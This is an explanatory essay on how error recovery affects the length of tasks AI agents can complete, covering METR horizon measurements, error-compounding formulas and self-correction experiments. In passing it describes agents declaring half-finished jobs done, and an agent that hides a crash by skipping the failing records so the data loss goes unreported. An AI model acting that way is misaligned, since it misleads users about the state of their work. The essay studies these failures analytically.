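# Error recovery as a threshold for how long a task AI agents can complete

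## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It works through a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Error recovery is an agent's ability to notice that something has gone wrong during a task, find where, and fix it so that the task can still succeed. Researchers who forecast AI progress disagree about how much this ability affects the length of the tasks agents can complete. Some hold that once agents recover from mistakes reliably enough, that length will grow very fast, or even without limit.

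Moving a company's customer database to a new system takes long enough for error recovery to matter. Suppose an agent has to study the layout of the old database, write a program that converts each record, copy several million records, connect the company's other software to the new system and delete the old one. The old system stores dates with the day first. Early on, the agent picks a date reader that takes the first number as the month, unless that number is above 12. 25 April comes through correctly, but 3 April turns into 4 March. No error message appears, and more than a third of the dates in the new system are wrong.

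If the agent never checks the dates, everything it does afterwards uses bad data, and the migration fails even if the agent carries out every later step flawlessly. Renewal notices go out in the wrong month, and the agent deletes the old database on schedule, along with the only correct copy of the dates.

Now suppose the agent makes the same mistake but compares a thousand converted records with the originals before continuing. Several hundred dates do not match. The agent traces the mismatch to the date reader, changes one line and runs the conversion again. The mistake adds an hour to the migration, which still succeeds.

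### Steps, errors and recovery

A step is one unit of work in a task, such as an edit, a tool call or an inference. The per-step error rate, written ε, is the probability that the agent initially gets a step wrong. The recovery rate, r, is the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they ruin the task. If ε is 2%, an agent makes an average of ten errors in a 500-step task. If r is 90%, one of those ten remains.

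An unrecoverable error is one that ruins the task because the agent never notices it, notices it too late or cannot undo it. A recoverable error can become unrecoverable as work goes on. In the migration, the wrong date reader is easy to fix until the agent deletes the old database.

Task length can be measured in steps, as in mathematical models of the argument, or in the time a human expert would need, as in the best-known experiments. On either measure, the 50% horizon, H, is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

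### How METR measures horizons

Most published horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.

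Skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average made timed attempts at most of these tasks. The team collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the team counted every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a curve for each model:

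p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t the length of the task, h the model's horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so a task of length h has a predicted success rate of 50%. With natural logarithms, the formula equals p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). If β is 1, the predicted success rate is one third for tasks twice as long as the horizon and four fifths for tasks a quarter as long as the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The curve is a statistical description with no term for steps, mistakes or repairs, so any link between the horizon and recovery needs further evidence.

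METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the word "horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take two hours for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than for someone who knows the code. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

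METR also counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts. An early mistake in such a task can spoil later work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Human hours convert only roughly into steps. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, said in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that one intuition behind the measure is "the number of actions that are required to complete this task", but that this number is very hard to pin down. Agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks in 2025, with a great deal of reasoning between actions. Some tasks are long for reasons other than the number of steps. Rein's example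 is finding a collision in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, which requires specialist knowledge more than a long chain of actions.

Task difficulty for a model rises unevenly with the time a task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The horizon can grow quickly across a range like this without any change in how well models recover from errors.

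### The figures, from 2025 to late 2026

The March 2025 version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the best model at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The later version added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, and gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, the oldest model in the series, had a horizon of two seconds.

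Growth then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported time horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks in the suite were still too hard for the model. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

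METR's estimate of the pace had risen in January 2026, when it added longer tasks to the suite and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that revision, puts the new rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months would multiply the horizon by only 3.3 in a year.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

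The speed of growth is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains unresolved.

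### The argument in five premises

The argument about recovery tries to explain where such growth comes from and to predict where it leads.

1. A long task consists of many steps, and each step carries some chance of error.
2. An error that the agent does not repair ruins the task.
3. The chance of success therefore falls steeply as tasks get longer.
4. Reliable recovery removes that dependence on length. An agent that repairs its mistakes as it goes is hardly more likely to fail at a long task than at a short one.
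5. At some point recovery becomes reliable enough for this, and from then on the length of task that agents can complete grows very fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland have both made versions of this argument. They work together on a model that forecasts the automation of coding. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that, for software work that is easy to check, "sufficient generality and error recovery allows for infinite time horizon".

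The first premise is close to a description of long tasks. The second premise holds only for errors that matter. A misspelt comment in the migration program does no harm, and a customer might accept a new database with a handful of wrong dates. METR's scoring counts a partial result as a success or a failure depending on whether it reaches a set score, so "ruined" in the argument has to mean "below that score".

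METR's results broadly support the third premise, since models' average success rate falls steadily with the logarithm of the time the tasks take humans. But the falling success rates do not establish the premise's claim that accumulating errors cause the decline. Longer tasks may simply contain harder steps, as the hashing task does, and a model that cannot do one essential step will fail however well it corrects its other mistakes.

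Part of the evidence linking recovery to task length comes from failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures and 2 of the o1 failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The researchers list a greater ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons grew, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better tool use. The samples are small, o1 was failing at harder tasks, and cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The comparison makes it plausible that recovery improved between the two models and helped lengthen their horizons, but it doesn't separate the effect of recovery from that of the other three causes. The fifth premise requires a point at which recovery becomes good enough to change the relation between task length and success, and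 the comparison gives no evidence of one.

### Steep growth, a threshold and a horizon without limit

"Grows very fast" can stand for three different claims, and writers often run them together.

The weakest claim is that task length grows steeply. METR's figures support this, and it can hold without any special level of error recovery. If an agent improves from leaving one error unrepaired in every hundred steps to one in every thousand, it can work about ten times as long before an error ruins the task, with no sudden jump at any rate in between.

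Growth can be steeper still if it is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time, or less added input, than the one before. Whether horizons grow this way is disputed. In its first paper, METR compared several curves and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In September 2025, Rein's low-confidence best guess was that horizons had moved to a faster but still steady exponential, doubling about every four months. The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 fits a single change of pace and a continuing acceleration equally well. *METR Time Horizons* favours the single change and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power.

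The claim that there is a threshold is stronger. A threshold is a value of some ability at which behaviour changes in kind. For recovery, it would be a value of r below which the chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer, and above which it does not. A steep rise in a plot of horizons against time is not enough to establish a threshold, because a smooth relation between recovery and task length can produce an equally steep rise.

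The strongest claim is that the horizon has no limit, meaning that an agent succeeds at least half the time on a task of any length. This claim depends on the agent's reliability at the millionth step as much as at the first. If every step carries a constant one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable error, the 50% horizon is still finite, at about 690,000 steps, though that is enormous by present standards.

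Forecasts can depend heavily on which claim the forecasters accept. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement over superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. They forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers, and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to that point. Yet Kokotajlo's median estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was that an Automated Coder requires an 80% horizon of one year. Steady growth would reach that horizon without any threshold. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 12-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months would bring this figure to a working year of 2,000 hours in about three years.

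## How errors compound when nothing is repaired

Take an agent that never repairs anything, so that r is zero and one wrong step ruins the task. If every step carries the same chance of error, ε, whatever came before it, the agent gets the first step right with probability 1 − ε, the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and all n steps of a task with probability

P(n) = (1 − ε)^n

At the 50% horizon, (1 − ε)^H = 1/2. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives H · ln(1 − ε) = −ln 2, and therefore

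H = ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε)

For a small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε, so the horizon is about 0.69/ε. Each added step reduces the success rate by the same proportion, as in radioactive decay. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a half-life model of this kind for METR's results.

| Per-step error rate (ε) | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | practically zero |
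| 1% | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 95% |

A tenfold cut in the error rate can add thousands of steps to an agent's horizon while barely changing its accuracy per step. Improving from 90% to 99% accuracy per step is a gain of nine percentage points and lengthens the horizon by about 62 steps, while improving from 99.9% to 99.99% is a gain of less than a tenth of a point but lengthens it by more than 6,000 steps.

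*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while task length grows exponentially. As accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%, the horizon doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so each doubling takes a smaller improvement in accuracy than the one before. An error rate that keeps halving is therefore enough to produce an exponential trend like METR's, even if agents never recover from errors.

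On their plot of horizon against accuracy, sharp growth starts at about 80% accuracy, and they describe it as coming "after a certain (high) threshold". But the formula strictly has no threshold, since halving the error rate ε roughly doubles the horizon from any starting point. The curve seems to take off because, as accuracy approaches 100%, each halving of the error rate adds less accuracy but still roughly doubles the horizon.

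Measurements of current agents give a rough idea of ε. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, reports the share of steps on which a tool call failed for 15 recent models. This share ranges from 0.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. If every such failure ruined the task, the horizons would range from 231 steps down to 43. But a failed tool call is usually easy to notice and often easy to fix, and the failure rate doesn't include silent mistakes like the misread dates in the database migration.

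### LeCun's argument about generated text

The best-known use of the formula comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, who titled one of his 2023 slides "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take each token as input for the next. LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. More training can reduce e but not to zero, so long answers almost always go wrong.

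Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if the per-token error rate e is 1%, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens. If e is 0.1%, that would take about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems, since it assumes that e is constant, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired.

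One reply is that most deviations are harmless. Many wordings express the same correct answer, so an unusual word choice seldom prevents one. Even in arithmetic, where each step has one right result, a wrong step doesn't always make the final answer wrong. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested 15 models on multi-step calculations. For seven of them, 12% to 20% of problems ended in the correct answer despite a wrong intermediate step. Accuracy still fell as the calculations got longer.

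Few people defend the independence assumption. LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself as it writes, because its training data pulls it back towards the truth.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model that reasons in writing can write down a wrong answer, notice the problem and replace it with a right one. The chance that the final answer is wrong rises and then falls as the text gets longer, which could not happen if errors only accumulated.

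After these replies, e must mean the chance per token of an unrecoverable error, and the argument is strong only if that chance is fairly constant and not tiny. LeCun has not changed his conclusion. Brown University (2026) reported an April talk in which he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, though there he emphasized the kinds of data they fail to learn from.

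### Copying an expert

Robotics researchers met a related problem long before modern language models existed. Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert. For example, researchers record how a person steers a car and train the program to choose the same action in each recorded situation. The program may match the expert in 99% of those situations and still drive the car off the road. After one small mistake, the car is closer to the edge than the expert ever drove, and the recordings contain no examples of how to get back.

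Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. If J stands for the total expected cost, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The learner has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. That mistake can lead to up to T errors, because in unfamiliar territory the learner may do everything wrong from then on. Multiplying T, ε and T gives an expected total of up to about T²ε errors.

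In some problems, mistakes do grow with the square of the number of steps, so the square is not just the result of a loose proof. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own predictions instead, their formula gives an average of about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100, which is more than fifty times as many mistakes in a sequence ten times as long.

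A better bound holds if ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the middle of the road within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

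Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. In each round, the learner attempts the task, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

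The improvement from T² to T depends on practice in the situations that mistakes create, and on those situations being recoverable. Even then, the number of mistakes grows linearly with the length of the task. A driver who wobbles a hundred times on a long journey still arrives, but on a task that tolerates no mistakes, this growth makes the success rate fall towards zero as the task gets longer.

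Language models also start out as imitators, since they learn to predict text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then trains them on their own output, including whatever follows from their mistakes.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a task models can complete when length is the only difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary pairing 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the task required and the sequence of words served as the plan, so any errors were errors of execution.

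They ran this test 100 times on each of seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and did not let the models reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

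Models stayed near-perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They began making errors when they had to keep a running total, and errors became much more common when they also had to look up the numbers.

The error rate also rose during a run, even though earlier mistakes did not count against later turns. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, whether or not that total was right.

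Accuracy could have fallen because the text in the model's context grew longer, or because of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, an effect of length alone. As they added more errors, accuracy fell further, although the length stayed the same.

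Larger models handled length better. Given a history with no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were close to perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy, like that of smaller models, dropped as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so size did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a history full of errors with more errors. Larger models are, if anything, better at picking up such a pattern.

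Thinking did eliminate self-conditioning, at least on this task. Thinking models are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode held steady at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong. This training may have optimized them for correct answers rather than likely continuations. The test also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the models reason afresh each time. Gemma3 models without such training still self-conditioned when prompted to show their working.

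Other remedies were less useful. Instructions to recheck the previous total before each turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checking filled up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but a running sum is unusual because it requires no history beyond the latest total.

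In a separate test, models received all the words at once and had to return only the final sum. The test measured the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Under the no-repair formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the error rates in popular versions of LeCun's argument. If each addition took only one token, an e of 0.1% would give a success rate of 11% on a list of that length. Only the final sum counted, so the test cannot show whether GPT-5 rarely made errors or often corrected them while thinking.

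Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent may repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one.

### Similar tests on newer models

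Pai and Xian (2026) tested a harder version of the same problem in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight thinking model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash (a short fingerprint of a text) through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. A single wrong digit makes the final hash wrong. At 99% accuracy per call, the no-repair formula predicts success in 14% of runs.

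With one provider, the model completed 34 runs and got 21 right (62%), which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint, some because the model looped or stopped early and others because the researchers abandoned them during development. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. When a completed run failed, the first wrong number stayed wrong to the end.

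The model succeeded only if its earlier reasoning stayed in its context. This fits poorly with the idea that deleting old reasoning protects thinking models from their past mistakes. Earlier text can carry errors forward, but it can also hold information the model still needs, and which effect matters more seems to depend on the task.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, followed up the running-sum work by giving Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task with thinking switched off. Error rates differed widely between parts of the same step. Across 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted the records it had processed. Its error rate in spotting duplicate records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some duplicates were by then much further back.

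Serval then added 10 to one of the model's counts. In all 20 runs, the model had only its own record to go by, and it kept counting from the false number and never corrected it. In another 20 runs, each message also included a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to it within two steps.

Models also copy wrong answers they have merely seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put mistaken answers to science questions into the context of seven open-weight models. More than 75% of the wrong answers the models then gave repeated one of those mistakes.

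In tasks other than a running sum, removing an error from the agent's history may not be enough, because the error may also exist in the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong restaurant in a weekly plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When they edited the history to make it appear that the right value had been saved, the share of remaining items that the new agent got right fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the error raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

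Success still falls with length for some of the strongest models of 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for 3D worlds in which one physical event sets off the next. On chains of 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the latter running in the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth of what they scored on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, so the software around a model matters too. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of everyday computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model completed more than 10%.

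### Where agents break down as tasks lengthen

Longer tasks in such benchmarks may also be harder in other ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tried to control for this with a benchmark called HORIZON. They started with short tasks that agents could do and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. They measured length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions did not make a task count as longer. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted the tasks in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs.

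In every setting, success rates held steady or fell slowly as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. Agents on websites reached this drop when tasks were only slightly longer, while those working with operating systems and databases could handle larger increases in length. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 4%.

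A constant error rate cannot compound into a fall that steep. Even if each of the three extensions had doubled the number of actions, an agent that succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks should still have succeeded on about 54% of the longest. Nearly 95% of the robot-arm failures were planning errors, such as telling an arm to grasp a second cube while it was still holding the first. The agents also had to write the whole plan before the simulator executed it, so they could not see a mistake and fix it. The figures reflect planning without feedback more than a gradual accumulation of random errors.

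The size of the drop is probably also overstated because, for the website and operating-system tasks, the researchers kept only those that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of these successes were probably lucky, which makes the starting point look better than it was.

Wang and colleagues call the breaking points "transition regions", narrow ranges of task length where success falls fast, and reject the idea of a precise threshold that holds across settings. Their breaking points are also task lengths, whereas the threshold in the argument about recovery is a level of ability.

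Their AI judge almost never attributed a failure to accumulated earlier errors. But in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data analyses, the largest group of long-horizon errors consisted of turns that were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. The results may differ partly because of how errors were labeled, since a bad early plan that ruins everything after it could be labeled as either a bad plan or accumulated error.

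### How real agents depart from the formula

Real agents break every assumption behind (1 − ε)^n, and the departures push in different directions.

If errors become more likely as a run goes on, success falls faster than the formula predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as rising linearly with the number of steps taken. The logarithm of the success rate after n steps then contains a term in n² as well as one in n. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps, the 50% horizon is about 286 steps, compared with 693 at a constant 0.1%. The paper measured a modest acceleration, over at most 60 steps.

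Risk can also be concentrated at the start, in which case extra length does less harm than the formula implies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. This is only weak evidence of a risky start, because the first fault would also come early if faults were frequent throughout.

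Agents often complete more long tasks when their errors cluster than when errors are independent. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its 500-step tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, for which the formula predicts a success rate of 0.7%. The agent succeeds about half the time, because most of its errors occur in tasks that an earlier error has already caused it to fail.

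Self-conditioning is also a form of dependence between errors, but it lowers the chance of success only if the agent can still recover from the first error. The further errors that the first one provokes then make recovery less likely. If the first error already ruins the task, they make no difference.

Harmless errors and successful repairs both raise the success rate above what the formula predicts, since only unrepaired errors that affect the result can ruin a task. The success rate falls below the prediction when a longer task needs a more complicated plan, as with the robot arms, because the steps are harder and an error rate measured on short tasks is too low. Repairs also create more chances for error, because failed attempts and retries can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

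## What noticing and repairing a mistake requires

The no-repair formula sets the recovery rate, r, to zero. Real agents repair some of their errors, but each repair depends on several steps succeeding. In the database migration, the agent had to fix the date reader, confirm that the new dates matched the originals, and keep the old database until they did.

### The parts of recovery

Recovery has five parts. Detection is noticing that something has gone wrong. Localization is finding the cause, which may lie many steps before the first visible symptom. Repair is choosing and carrying out a remedy, and verification is checking that the remedy worked and broke nothing else. Completion judgment is knowing when the work is finished. Without it, an agent may stop while errors remain or keep changing things that were already right.

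If an agent needs all five, the recovery rate is the product of their success rates:

r = p(detect) · p(locate) · p(repair) · p(verify) · p(finish)

Each factor is the chance that a part succeeds, given that the parts before it did. If every part succeeds 90% of the time, r is only 59%, and the agent would leave about four of the ten errors in the earlier 500-step example unrepaired. To reach an r of 90%, each part would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

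An agent's r can be no higher than the success rate of the weakest step in recovery. An agent that detects 30% of its errors has an r of 30% even if it does everything else perfectly.

Multiplying the chance of noticing a mistake by the chance of repairing it gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent recovers. A failed check can send the agent back for another try, so a repair that works half the time may work three quarters of the time over two attempts. An agent can also fix an error without noticing it, by redoing the work. Li (2026) found in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10% of its wrong math solutions as wrong, but corrected 29% of all its wrong solutions when told to check its work.

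Agents often misjudge whether a task is finished, but this judgment gets less study than the other parts of error recovery. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists declaring a half-finished job done as a typical agent failure. In half of the o1 failures that Kwa and colleagues read, the model gave up too early.

The recovery rate also leaves out the harm an agent does by "repairing" work that was right. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula that counts both effects when a model revises its answers. If a is the accuracy of the first answers and s the share of right answers that revision spoils, the formula comes to

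change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · s

If an agent gets 90% of answers right on the first try and revision corrects half of the wrong ones (r = 50%), accuracy rises by five percentage points, but that gain disappears if revision also spoils 5.6% of the right answers. In long tasks, even lower rates of spoiling do harm. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps takes 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so spoiling just 1% of the correct steps roughly doubles its error rate.

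### Fewer errors, more attempts and outside help

Fewer errors and better recovery both lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from the final results, so they have to examine the work in between. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines the written reasoning of eight thinking models on five sets of math problems, marking every point where a model reached an answer and then kept thinking. More than 90% of the passages that followed only confirmed the answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Thinking after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

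Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on reasoning that contained one to six successive answers to each problem. Training on six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by about four points, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers rather than from corrections. This measure counts only what happens after a complete answer, so it misses slips that a model catches partway through a calculation.

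Blind retrying also raises success rates. An agent that reruns a failed download may well succeed if the network was briefly down, but it will keep failing if the address is wrong. Recovery uses what went wrong to decide what to change. A fair test of recovery therefore compares it with the same number of independent attempts.

An agent's own recovery rate should include only errors that it would have found without a person pointing them out. If a customer calls to complain about a renewal notice and the agent then fixes the date reader, the customer detected the error. Test suites are less clear-cut because an agent can run one unaided, so its recovery rate depends on its tools as well as on the model.

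### Hard cases

Some cases are difficult to classify. Suppose the conversion program crashes on a customer record with no date and prints an error message that names the line. Detection takes no effort, and the message helps with localization. But if the agent tells the program to skip any record that causes a crash, it removes the symptom without recovering from the error, because the customer's record is now missing from the output.

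A wrong value is harder to detect when it is plausible. If an agent records 3 April as 4 March, the date still looks valid, so the agent has to check the records against the originals without any reason to suspect a mistake. Once it has done so, the mistake is easy to correct.

An agent can also correctly fix the wrong problem. It might see the mismatched dates, blame the time zone setting, find that the setting is wrong and correct it. The agent has recovered from one error, but the dates are still wrong. A second comparison with the originals would show this, so good verification can make up for poor localization.

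An agent sometimes tries to repair something that isn't wrong. While tidying up the new database, it may decide that a birth date of 29 February must be a mistake and change it to 28 February, making a correct record wrong. This counts as a new error, which adds to ε and has no effect on r.

Finally, an agent may abandon a plan that was working. For example, if copying the records takes nine hours, the agent may decide after six hours without a progress message that the job has frozen, stop it and switch to a different method. The records copied so far would all be correct, so checking them would not reveal the mistake, which was the decision to stop. To recover, the agent has to realize that the first method was working and resume it, if the partial copy still exists.

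### Early studies of self-correction

Most research on recovery uses a much simpler setting. A model answers a question, reviews its answer and may change it, all without outside information. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer questions, criticize their answers and answer again. After two rounds, accuracy was lower for every model on every benchmark. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school math. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where reviewing an answer often led it to switch to another plausible option.

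Earlier researchers had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the math problems. The model didn't have to detect its own mistakes, and it had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Self-criticism also did worse than retrying. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and gave an accuracy of 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

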